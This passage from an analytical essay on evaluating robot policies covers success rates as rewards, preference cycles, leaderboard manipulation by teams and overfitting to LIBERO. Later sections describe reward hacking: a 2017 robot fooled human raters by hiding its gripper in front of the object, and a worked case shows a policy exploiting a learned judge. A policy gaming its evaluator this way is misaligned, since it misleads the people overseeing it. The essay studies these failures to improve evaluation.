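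A ranking also cannot isolate the effect of one condition, such as lighting, because evaluators change the room, objects, cameras and task all at once. If a policy loses more often in dim rooms, the cause may be the light, or the evaluator who works in those rooms may prefer difficult tasks. Nguyen and colleagues point out the same problem with their success rates by difficulty, because harder tasks may have come up more often on some robots than on others. To measure the effect of light, an evaluator has to run the policy again with only the lighting changed. Atreya and colleagues see RoboArena as a complement to small controlled tests of this kind.

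## Does the choice of evaluation bring a reward specification back in?

Developers can train a generalist policy without writing a reward function, but testing it requires somebody to decide which outcomes are good. One could argue that this only moves the reward function from the people who train the policy to the people who test it, and for success rates a few lines of algebra prove this.

### A success rate is an expected return

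Let the criterion $c$ give a rollout $\tau$ with instruction $g$ a mark of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Now define a reward that pays nothing until the last step $T$ and then pays the mark. Its expected return is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{0+\dots+0}_{T-1\text{ steps}}+\,c(\tau,g)\big]=P(\text{success})$$

A policy's true success rate is its expected return under a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The RoboColosseum card for closing a laptop is therefore also a reward function, whether or not anybody trains on it. It gives 1 if the lid is completely closed within 20 seconds and 0 otherwise. A progress score is also an expected return, with a fraction as the final reward.

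The choice of tasks also affects the reward. If task $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the test, pays $r_k$ for a success, and the policy succeeds at it with probability $p_k$, the score is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k\,p_k$$

A task's weight in the score is $w_k r_k$, how often it is tested times the reward for success, so testing drawers twice as often has the same effect on their weight as doubling the reward for opening one. On the Franka arm, Nguyen and colleagues found that LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every rollout but never got a marker into its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 88% of the time. In a test with only these two tasks, LingBot-VLA v2 would have the higher overall success rate if drawers made up more than 47% of the rollouts.

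The equivalence has two limits. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and some sensible criteria don't fit that form. David Abel and colleagues proved this in 2021 in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. For example, suppose a robot puts one mug in each of two cupboards, and the owner wants the handles to point the same way, left or right. The robot's state shows only the cupboard it is working on. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards at the two cupboards, both matching arrangements must earn more than both mismatched ones, so

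$$\big[r_1(L)+r_2(L)\big]+\big[r_1(R)+r_2(R)\big]>\big[r_1(L)+r_2(R)\big]+\big[r_1(R)+r_2(L)\big]$$

But the two sides contain the same four terms, so no such reward exists. An evaluator can easily apply the criterion by opening both cupboards. A success criterion is thus a reward for the whole rollout, and a learner could use it only if its state recorded what it had done earlier.

The equivalence also requires the evaluator to average the marks. Suppose one policy always puts away mugs on its left and never those on its right, while another does the reverse. If the score is the success rate on the worse side, both get 0%. A third policy that flips a coin before each rollout to decide which of the two to copy gets 50%. No reward could produce these scores, because the third policy's expected return would have to be the average of the other two, which is 0%. An evaluator who scores by the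 worst case still specifies what counts as good, but not with a reward in the usual sense.

### When preferences run in a circle

Pairwise comparisons seem to avoid the problem, since an evaluator can prefer one rollout without writing a criterion. But the Bradley-Terry model gives each policy a single ability number $\theta$. This amounts to assuming that every policy has a hidden utility, which evaluators perceive with some noise. The assumption can be wrong, and there is a simple check. Write $\ell_{AB}$ for the log-odds that A beats B. Under the model, $\ell_{AB}=\theta_A-\theta_B$, so for any three policies

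$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=(\theta_A-\theta_B)+(\theta_B-\theta_C)+(\theta_C-\theta_A)=0$$

In the following invented example, 100 evaluators compare three policies that clear a table.

| Evaluators | What they care about most | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Speed | P, Q, R |
| 35 | Gentle handling | Q, R, P |
| 25 | A tidy result | R, P, Q |

Each evaluator ranks policies P, Q and R consistently, but as a group they prefer P to Q by 65 to 35, Q to R by 75 to 25, and R to P by 60 to 40. No utility function can match these majorities, because it would have to put P above Q, Q above R and R above P. The three log-odds add up to 2.12, but they would add up to zero if each were a difference in utility.

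The fitting procedure returns a ranking anyway. If every evaluator compares every pair, the abilities are 0.34 for Q, 0.27 for P and 0 for R, so Q comes first. Other reasonable rules give a different winner.

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all pairs compared equally often | Q |
| Bradley-Terry, P and Q compared twice as often as the other pairs | P |
| Most first choices | P |
| Ignore the narrowest majority (R over P) | P |
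| Fewest last places | Q |

The second row is troubling for evaluators who choose which pairs to run. Their preferences are the same as in the first row, but extra comparisons between P and Q give more weight to P's favourable result. If a hidden utility existed, extra comparisons would make the estimate more precise without changing what it converges to. Removing R from the leaderboard also puts P ahead of Q, although the evaluators' preferences between P and Q have not changed.

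Win rates can form a circle even when there is only one evaluator. Suppose the evaluator would rate P's rollouts 2, 4 or 9, Q's 1, 6 or 8, and R's 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. P then beats Q in five of nine possible pairings, Q beats R in five of nine, and R beats P in five of nine. The evaluator has a utility for rollouts, and all three policies average 5 on it, but win rates don't show how large the differences between rollouts are. Success-based ratings, such as the one in RoboColosseum's Open Track, avoid such circles because they score each attempt separately.

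It isn't clear how often circles occur with real robots. In RoboArena, plain Bradley-Terry nearly matched the ranking by average progress, so any circles there were probably weak. Evaluators should still check for them, because the fitted ranking doesn't show them. *AnyRank* similarly criticizes Bradley-Terry models because they tend to return a definite order but can have high error rates when data are limited.

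How the evaluator handles ties also affects how large a policy's lead appears. Jangir and colleagues let crowdworkers declare a tie but left ties out when they fitted the model. Suppose policy A beats policy B 12 times, loses 8 times and ties 80 times. Without the ties, A wins 60% of comparisons and leads by 0.41 in log-odds. If each tie counts as half a win, A wins 52% and leads by only 0.08.

When evaluators want different things, a separate ranking for each group may be more useful than a compromise. Each group in the example has a consistent ranking. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) is a benchmark built around personal preferences about how a robot should do a household task. Its reviewers initially disagreed on 11.8% of cases when they checked demonstrations and their labels, so people can mostly agree on whether a robot met a stated preference.

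### How much each choice changes the result

The choice of tasks and robots can change a ranking almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues ranked five fine-tuned VLAs by average progress on each of RoboColosseum's four robots.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
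| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| G0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 16 |

They measured the agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if all the policies have the same sum of ranks. For $m$ rankings of $n$ policies, with rank sums $R_i$ and average sum $\bar R$,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}=\frac{12\times 38}{16\times 120}=0.24$$

Nguyen and colleagues call this weak agreement, which overstates it. Random rankings have an average $W$ of $1/m$, or 0.25 for four robots, so on average, a policy's rank on one robot did not predict its rank on another.

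Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, where no policy completed a task, so its ranking deserves little weight. Without it, $W$ rises to 0.51, and π0.5 comes first or second on every remaining robot. Three random rankings would agree at least that well about one time in five. Each robot also had its own tasks, so the results don't show whether the robot's body or the tasks caused the disagreement. Either cause would be a reason for someone choosing a policy to test it on their own robot and tasks.

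The rankings also changed between RoboColosseum's two tracks, the Open Track without task-specific training and the Fine-tune Track with it.

| Robot | Rank correlation between tracks | Pairs of VLAs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | −0.20 | 4 of 10 |
| Franka | −0.40 | 3 of 10 |
| YAM | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |

On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second to last. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this purely as a difference between generalising and adapting, because the tracks also used different tasks, starting checkpoints and ranking measures. Part of the SO-101 disagreement could be noise, since results from two halves of that robot's Open Track sites barely agreed. But only 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept the same order, slightly fewer than the 15 expected by chance, so a buyer who plans to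 fine-tune a policy shouldn't rely on a ranking from a test without fine-tuning.

Separate leaderboards also differ on which models are best. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* finds no consensus among RoboLab, RoboArena and MolmoSpaces, a simulation benchmark that can include mobile robots. Even within RoboLab when the post was written, π0.5 came second over all tasks, but another policy, DreamZero, came second on the complex ones.

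Changing the criterion had a smaller effect in these data. On each of the three robots, the policy ranked first by success is also ranked first by progress. The full order is the same under both criteria on the SO-101. On the Franka and YAM arms, only GR00T N1.7 and LingBot-VLA v2 swap places, with GR00T N1.7 ahead by success on one arm and by progress on the other.

RoboArena's data allow a comparison of all three criteria: preference, progress and success. Preferences and progress scores gave similar overall rankings, even though evaluators sometimes gave two policies equal progress scores and still clearly preferred one. When Snyder and colleagues compared success with progress on the same evaluations, progress scores separated all the policies in 1,419 trials, 560 fewer than success marks required. In this case, the criterion mainly affected how many trials it took to reach a conclusion.

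Rankings seem to change more when the criteria measure how carefully a robot behaves. In *RoboEval*, three or four different models came first on measures such as collisions and slipping objects, depending on the task. Ranking models by success is therefore a poor substitute for ranking them by safety.

The evidence about judges is less direct, because none of these studies had researchers and laypeople rank the same rollouts. RoboArena's evaluators worked at universities, while Jangir and colleagues used crowdworkers, who had to give the expected answer to at least 8 of 10 questions in an entry quiz. Jangir and colleagues also report that asking for written reasons made the judgments more accurate. Such checks are sensible for filtering out people who click at random, but a preference can be accurate only if there is a right answer, and here the researchers decided what it was. Some of the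 agreement between crowdworkers and researchers may therefore arise because the quiz selected people who agreed with the researchers.

Laypeople misjudge robots in other settings. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed videos to 9,341 people in six countries. Without extra information, they recognised only 36.5% of computer-generated videos as such, and picked the right range of tasks for the robot 27.9% of the time. These questions were about single videos. Choosing the better of two attempts at the same task requires less background knowledge, but a viewer who doesn't know what is hard for a robot may still be impressed by the wrong things.

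*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analysed expert ratings of solutions submitted for Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot, and found that evaluators with more similar expertise had more similar preferences. This supports the idea that background matters, though judging a proposed solution is quite different from watching a robot put away a mug.

Other studies suggest that disagreements about individual rollouts often average out, so people can still agree on which policy is better, at least when the difference is large. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) had six people compare two policies in 20 scenes for each of two tasks, without knowing which policy was which. Their agreement on individual scenes was moderate, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.45 for one task and 0.37 for the other, but all six preferred the same policy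 in most scenes. In *Eval-Actions*, each expert's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with those of the other nine. Neither study compared groups with different backgrounds.

The aggregation rule can change which policy ranks first even when every individual score stays the same. On the SO-101, the success rates after fine-tuning were as follows.

| Task | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
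| Stack bowls | 96% | 92% |
| Take out screwdriver | 80% | 84% |
| Stand bottle upright | 96% | 80% |
| Stack cubes | 68% | 84% |
| Put cube in drawer | 72% | 48% |
| Mean | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Median | 80% | 84% |

GR00T N1.7 has the higher mean, and π0.5 has the higher median because its poor result on the drawer task hardly affects the median. With 25 rollouts per task, their results are too close to show which policy is better. But a leaderboard still ranks one first, and the choice between mean and median determines which.

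Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, studied such rules for language models by treating a leaderboard as an election with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score. For MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the median over 22 models was 16 subjects if the leaderboard used the mean score, 23 if it used the median score, and 29 if the winner had to match or beat every rival on at least half the subjects. The median was 44.5 subjects if the leaderboard used the mean win rate, which averages the share of models that a model matches or beats on each subject.

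These numbers measure resistance to manipulation, not how often the rules disagree about an honest ranking. But they show how differently the rules respond to the same change in scores. A few very large gains can raise a mean, whereas a model can gain only a limited number of places on any one task. Gordienko and colleagues also point out the trade-off from the table-clearing example. Under the mean win rate, the order of two models can depend on which others are present. Comparing models two at a time avoids this but can produce a circle. In each of their two language benchmarks, one model beat all the others in pairwise comparisons, so there was no circle at the top.

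### Why an evaluation is easier to specify

The algebra shows that a success criterion is a reward, but there are good reasons to think that writing one for evaluation is much easier than writing one for training.

An evaluation criterion only has to mark correctly the rollouts that the tested policies produce. Two criteria that agree on all of those rollouts give every policy the same score, even if they disagree on others. The laptop card, for example, doesn't forbid closing the lid on a pair of scissors. This omission matters only if a tested policy does it, and then the evaluator can add a rule and mark the videos again. A developer who trained on the incomplete reward might have to retrain the policy. A learner is also more likely than a fixed policy to find such gaps, because it searches for new ways to earn reward.

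Evaluators can also leave a criterion vague and rely on a person to judge each case. People mostly agree on whether a bowl is stacked properly, even if nobody has defined how far it may lean. A formula for that judgment is hard to write and may be less reliable than the person, as with the kitchen simulator's check that passed a mug lying on its side.

An evaluation criterion doesn't have to help a policy learn. If an untrained policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and each takes three minutes, a learner would wait about 500 hours on average for its first reward. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for steps along the way, but the robot can learn unwanted behavior from each one, such as touching a mug repeatedly without lifting it. An evaluator doesn't need these smaller rewards, because 25 failures in 25 attempts are enough to show that a policy isn't ready.

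An evaluator can also report successes, broken plates and completion times separately, rather than combining them into one number, and let each reader decide how to weigh speed against breakage. In standard reinforcement learning, an engineer has to settle that trade-off before training. Finally, Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once it is a target, is less of a concern for a criterion that nobody trains on, because training doesn't push the policy to exploit it.

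On this view, training by imitation reduces the work of specification and postpones it until there is a policy to look at. A developer collects demonstrations without writing down why they are good, watches what the policy does, and only then decides which differences matter. The view seems right about the amount of work, and it explains why people can evaluate policies on tasks for which nobody has managed to write a good reward, but the remaining choices still aren't neutral.

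Research on self-driving cars shows how a simple score can hide an unreasonable trade-off. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from published papers. One check finds the crash rate at which a reward function gives driving and staying parked the same expected score. Some of the functions score driving above staying parked even for cars that crash far more often than drunk teenage drivers do. They note that their checks are also useful for performance metrics.

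The same check is revealing for a success rate. Suppose a policy puts a plate in a rack with probability $p$ and otherwise drops and breaks it, while another policy never moves. If both kinds of failure score 0, the first policy wins whenever $p$ is above zero, so a robot that breaks 95 plates out of 100 ranks above one that breaks none. If a broken plate costs nine times as much as a racked plate is worth, the first policy should win only if

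$$p-9(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>0.9$$

RoboColosseum has a mild form of this problem. It gives a rollout stopped for safety the same zero as one in which the robot does nothing, although the published results mark the two abandoned tests.

A criterion may only have to handle outcomes that occur, but new policies can fail in new ways. *CriticHack* (2026) tested the learned judge Robometer on 20,992 rollouts from 41 policy checkpoints. Its average score was 0.65 for successes and 0.14 for most failures, but 0.70 for failures in which the robot handled the wrong object. Suppose these averages hold for two new policies. One succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails in an ordinary way, and the other succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise handles the wrong object. Robometer would give the first an average score of 0.45 and the second 0.69, ranking the worse policy higher. The flaw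 would not affect the ranking if no policy handled the wrong object, so an evaluator has to keep checking the criterion as policies change.

### What an evaluator should disclose

Since different choices suit different users, evaluators should publish enough for readers to replace the choices they disagree with. They should list each task with its weight and explain who chose the tasks and weights, and why. They should also report results separately for each task and robot. Because Nguyen and colleagues did this, a reader can compare the mean with the median or leave out the humanoid, which wouldn't be possible with only an overall score.

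The full criterion should include the time limit, the number of retries allowed and how a rollout is scored if an operator stops the robot. Evaluators should count damage and near-accidents separately from other failures. If possible, they should also publish videos of all rollouts so that someone with a different criterion can rescore them.

Readers also need to know who judged the rollouts, how the judges were recruited and screened, and what instructions they received. *R2S-Eval* gave its annotators four criteria to judge by, whereas Atreya and colleagues let the evaluators decide how to judge. Both papers call the results preferences, but the *R2S-Eval* labels partly reflect criteria the annotators did not choose. Having several people judge the same sample of pairs would show how much the ranking depends on individual taste.

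The most useful disclosure for pairwise rankings is a table of wins, losses and ties for every pair of policies. Readers can use it to check for cycles by adding up the log-odds, see whether some pairs were compared much more often than others, and count ties differently. The evaluator should choose the aggregation rule before seeing the results and report the ranking under at least one other reasonable rule. If the order changes, the evaluator can report a tie or explain which users each order suits.

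Disclosure is unlikely to help a general audience much, though. When Nakajima added text to robot videos stating whether they contained computer-generated images or remote control by a person, viewers' accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points from 62.0% for computer-generated images and by 2.9 points from 52.4% for remote control. Engineers choosing a policy have more reason to read the details, and they can use the scores for each task to recalculate the ranking for their own mix of tasks.

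## What happens when the evaluation becomes a target or a training signal?

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, for example, a robot beat the human world record for 100 metres. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (2026), the robots in that race ran into a barrier instead of stopping as a human runner would, and one caught fire. The race is timed only to the finish line, so a team that only wants to win has little reason to teach its robot to slow down afterwards.

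A developer seeking a high rank for a robot policy can influence the evaluators, tune the policy to the test tasks, or train it on the evaluators' scores. The problem with training on the scores is harder to spot because it can also make the policy more useful.

### Influencing the comparisons

RoboArena depends on volunteers and uses credits to encourage them to take part. For each comparison a team runs, it earns a credit for one comparison of its own policy. Atreya and colleagues argue that this takes a team about as much work as testing the policy on its own robot, but gets the policy tested in many more places. Teams without a robot can't earn credits, so several institutions agreed to donate a base number of comparisons for all users to share.

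Teams earn credits for the number of comparisons they run, regardless of how carefully they run them. Credits also attract evaluators who have their own policies on the leaderboard, and RoboArena's blinding is weakest against these evaluators. Because developers host their own policies, an evaluator could recognise the network address of their team's computer, or check that computer's log and find pictures of the table in front of them.

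Atreya and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not investigated evaluators who deliberately tamper with results, for example by entering random preferences or misleading explanations. They also discussed Goodhart's law and thought over-optimisation was less likely in robotics for the time being, because policies still performed so poorly. That argument is reasonable for developers who tune a policy to the test, but it doesn't apply to tampering, because an evaluator can misreport a comparison between two bad policies as easily as between two good ones.

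The maintainers found some evidence of manipulation within about a year. In mid-June, Pertsch (2026) wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that they had seen it over the previous few weeks, that other people in robotics had pointed out part of it, and that they had taken steps to protect the benchmark. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, which refers to a thread by Atreya, adds that some teams had volunteered to evaluate policies but often didn't complete all the evaluations they were assigned. The leaderboard now marks policies that have few comparisons.

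The blog post doesn't name these teams or explain why they left evaluations unfinished, and the effect on the ranking depends on the reason. If a team stops whenever it runs out of time, the leaderboard only loses data, but if it stops when its own policy is losing, the remaining results are biased. Suppose a policy meets equally good opponents 100 times, and its developers abandon 20 of the 50 sessions that it is losing. Its record would then be 50 wins and 30 losses, a lead of 89 points on the chess-like scale that RoboColosseum uses. If they had abandoned 20 sessions at random, the expected record would be 40 wins and 40 losses.

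The blog post doesn't claim that any team did this. But RoboArena's server, as its designers described it in 2025, cancels unfinished sessions after a time limit, so it treats a deliberate exit like a lost internet connection. Maintainers could look for deliberate exits by checking whether a team finishes sessions less often when its own policy is one of the two being compared.

Random preferences do less harm, because on average they shrink the gaps between policies without changing the order.

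A single false result matters most for a policy with few comparisons. If a policy has won $w$ of $n$ comparisons against average opponents, its estimated ability is roughly $\ln\frac{w}{n-w}$. Turning one loss into a win then raises the estimate by about

$$\frac{n}{w(n-w)}$$

which is $4/n$ for a policy that wins half the time. With 20 comparisons, that is 35 rating points, and with 1,000 it is less than one. The new markers on RoboArena's leaderboard thus warn readers about tampering as well as luck, although they prevent neither.

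The published comparisons above include no similar audit of robot leaderboards, but *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) audits chatbot and sports rankings. It estimates how strongly each comparison affects a Bradley-Terry ranking, then deletes or reverses the most influential results until a different competitor comes first.

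| Data | Comparisons | Deletions needed | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena 55k (votes on chatbots) | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena (chatbots that accept images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (web programming) | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench (expert judgments of chatbots) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

Reversing a result usually shifts the margin about twice as much as deleting it, because a reversal takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. If A leads B by 52 wins to 48, reversing three of A's wins or deleting five puts B ahead.

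These are worst cases, because the method has access to every result and picks the most damaging changes. Random changes hardly affected the overall ranking of Arena 55k. The numbers also partly measure how close the models were. If two models are practically tied, a handful of votes will determine which comes first, and an accurate leaderboard would report a tie.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test, in which the overtaking model's confidence interval had to lie entirely above the other's. Passing it took 13 times as many changes on average. In Arena 55k, moving a model across the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place required reversing 12 of the 57,477 votes under the stricter test and one under the ordinary test. Reporting ties when intervals overlap is clearly worthwhile, but 12 votes is still very few.

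Removing a competitor can reorder the others in real rankings too. Removing the most influential model from Arena 55k, along with its 6.2% of the comparisons, changed the positions of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. Maintainers who expel a policy for cheating would face the same problem, because its results also affected how the other policies ranked.

Faking votes takes much more work on a robot leaderboard than on a chatbot leaderboard. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated Chatbot Arena offline and found that an attacker could promote a favourite model or demote its rivals with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no defences such as bot detection. A script can cast a thousand votes, but a thousand robot comparisons at ten minutes each would take 167 hours. But robot leaderboards have far fewer honest results to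 outweigh false ones. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 sessions in the July release, so a team that ran 200 of them would have supplied about 5% of the data.

Developers can also benefit from luck, without manipulating votes, by testing several variants of a model and keeping only the best scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) alleges that Chatbot Arena let a few providers test variants privately and retract scores they didn't like. One provider tested 27 variants. According to Cohere, a language model developer, the analysis covers 2 million comparisons of 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

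Reporting the best of several robot checkpoints creates the same bias, which shrinks with more comparisons per checkpoint. If 27 equally good checkpoints each have an even chance of winning each of 100 comparisons, the luckiest will win about 60% on average. With 10,000 comparisons each, the luckiest will win only about 51%.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena argues that the claimed effect is overstated. It says that any provider may test several variants and that repeated scores for the same checkpoint differ only within their confidence intervals. Arena believes a real gain in score requires a better model. It also says it shows the best models more often regardless of who made them. After talking to the critics, Arena planned changes to its policies.

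Choosing the best of 27 variants can find a better model if the variants really differ, but the winner's score will still be somewhat too high. The excess is small when there are many votes, as Arena argues. Robot leaderboards have fewer votes, so the critics' concern applies more strongly to them. RoboArena's credits limit the problem a little, because a team that wants more than its share of donated comparisons has to run one comparison for each extra one it requests.

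### Fitting the policy to the test

LIBERO, a simulation benchmark from 2023, is probably the best-known example of a robot benchmark that policies have overfit. Developers usually train a policy on demonstrations of its tasks, then test it on the same tasks in nearly the same scenes. Many policies now succeed more than 90% of the time.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, a 2025 audit, Xueyang Zhou and colleagues altered the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Success rates that had been above 90% on the standard test fell to 0%. Some policies still made the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and their actions didn't change when the instruction was gibberish.

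*LIBERO-Plus*, by Senyu Fei and colleagues, varied seven factors, including the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and sensor noise. Modest changes lowered success from 95% to below 30%, and the policies were especially sensitive to camera positions and starting poses. Further tests showed that the policies tended to ignore the instructions altogether, which would explain why rewording them made little difference.

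In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues built a small network with 90 million parameters and no component for processing language. It scored at or near the best published results on LIBERO, so a high score there is no evidence that a policy understands instructions. On CALVIN, another simulation benchmark, they moved the blocks to random positions within the range covered by the training data, and every policy they tested did worse. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 had fewer problems, but researchers cite them far less often as evidence of progress.

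Jiang and colleagues also found that most of the reported gains on LIBERO cannot be shown to be statistically significant. When success rates are already close to 100%, there is little room for a measurable gain. For example, if two policies succeed in 97% and 98% of 500 rollouts each, the p-value for the difference is about 0.31.

These audits show that LIBERO scores are a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but they don't establish that developers were optimizing for the benchmark. A policy trained on a scene from only one camera position might well fail when the camera moves, even if its developers didn't care about its rank. Comparing older and newer policies on both the original and the altered tests would help distinguish these explanations. If scores rise on both, developers are making general progress, but if scores rise only on the original, developers have probably kept the design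 changes that suit that test. Jiang and colleagues call this gradual process creeping overfitting and include it among the four problems they check for.

NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* argues that a good result in the simulator where a policy was trained shows only that the policy memorised the setup. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument because it offers RoboLab as an alternative, but the *LIBERO-PRO* results support the argument.

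When the list of tasks is fixed, developers can also work out where extra training would raise their score most. Chen and colleagues compute RoboDojo's overall simulation score by averaging five abilities equally, so that an ability with many tasks doesn't dominate. Generalisation has 12 tasks and memory has 6. A ten-point gain on one memory task raises the overall score by 0.33 points, twice as much as the same gain on a generalisation task, so a team that cared only about its rank would work on memory first.

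Even without such tuning, a model can rank first because the mix of tasks happens to suit it. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo's simulation leaderboard. Understanding Robots found that the model did very well on tasks that call for general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. With a couple more tasks that require precision, another model might have ranked first. RoboDojo has since separated the scores of systems like GPT-6 Astra from those of VLAs and world models.

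Training for particular tasks is often sensible. Most robots in commercial use repeat a narrow job, and a buyer who needs shirts folded should want a robot that has practised folding shirts. But the robot's result on shirts is then less evidence of how well it would fold towels, and a benchmark for generalist policies relies on inferring performance on untested tasks from performance on tested ones.

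### Training on the evaluators' marks

Evaluators produce training data as well as rankings. The July release of RoboArena's data contains 10,783 rollouts with videos, preferences, success scores and written comments, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. A developer can use such data to train a reward model, which gives a rollout $\tau$ with instruction $g$ a score $R_\phi(\tau,g)$. If an evaluator preferred rollout $\tau^+$ to rollout $\tau^-$, training reduces the loss

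$$L(\phi)=-\ln\sigma\big(R_\phi(\tau^+,g)-R_\phi(\tau^-,g)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with rollouts in place of policies. With progress scores, the network learns to predict the evaluator's score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a policy to earn a high average $R_\phi$. People's evaluations of the robot's behavior thus become a reward function, which imitation learning did not use.

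Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward, a reward model, partly on RoboArena's rollouts and human scores, then used the 8B version to provide rewards for reinforcement learning on a real robot. The policy learned better than with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with rewards from a person. Evaluation labels can therefore help produce better policies, which is a good reason to publish them.

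The danger is that the learner will also find behaviour that the reward model overrates, as Robometer does when a robot handles the wrong object. Suppose a policy has to fetch a small mug that stands behind a large box. If it reaches for the mug, it succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails in the ordinary way. If it reaches for the box, it picks the box up 95% of the time. With the average scores from *CriticHack* (0.65 for a success, 0.70 for the wrong object and 0.14 for other failures), the expected rewards are

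$$\text{mug: }0.6\times0.65+0.4\times0.14=0.45,\qquad \text{box: }0.95\times0.70+0.05\times0.14=0.67$$

Reinforcement learning would teach the policy to pick up the box. This is a hypothetical case based on measured averages, but a simulated robot has exploited a learned judge in much the same way.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained policies with a reward model that had itself been trained on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from Human Preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people who compared the clips, so the reward model learned to reward the behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

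That policy was learning a single task, and a generalist policy that starts from thousands of demonstrations may be less likely to find such a trick. But the trick worked because the judge had a limited view, which is still a common problem. RoboArena's evaluators stand beside the robot and can see whether the gripper is touching the object. A reward model trained on their ratings has only the camera images, so it can make mistakes that the evaluators wouldn't.

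*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how this kind of problem grows during training. The experiments used language models, with a second, larger reward model standing in for human judgment. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The change in true quality under reinforcement learning roughly followed

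$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality rises until $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, then declines, and is back where it started at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. The score from the reward model that the policy is training on can keep rising in the meantime, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when to stop. Robot policies may follow a different curve, but the practical advice is the same: have people mark a fresh sample of rollouts during training.

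A judge used to train a policy is also a poor choice for evaluating it, because the policy may have learned the judge's mistakes. RoboArena can still rank policies trained on its published scores, since people judge them on new tasks. However, the ranking will then partly measure how well each policy has learned these evaluators' preferences, which users may not share.

Evaluators could prevent this by keeping their marks private, but then nobody else could check for errors or apply a different criterion. As a compromise, they could publish older rollouts and hold back the most recent ones until the next release.

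### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it makes harder | What remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layouts (RoboDojo) | Memorising the public layouts | Training on the same tasks | More rollouts per entry |
| Released checkpoints and code (RoboDojo) | Changing the policy during the test | Tuning it beforehand | Fewer commercial entries |
| In-house runs (RoboLab) | Tampering by entrants | Practising on public tasks | Staff time and reliance on one organisation |
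| Paid operators (RoboColosseum) | Tampering by rival developers | Careless or biased marks | Wages |
| Fresh tasks (RoboArena, RoboColosseum) | Memorising the tasks | Learning which tasks evaluators favour | Scores that are hard to compare over time |

RoboDojo's main test uses public layouts, so anyone can inspect them and repeat the evaluation. Before an entry counts as verified, Chen and colleagues also run it on hidden layouts to check that the results are consistent. A hidden simulated test as large as the public one (2,100 rollouts) would usually detect an overall drop of about four percentage points. On a single task with 50 rollouts, it would miss most drops smaller than 28 points. A team that submits many versions will also learn a little about the hidden layouts from each pass or fail.

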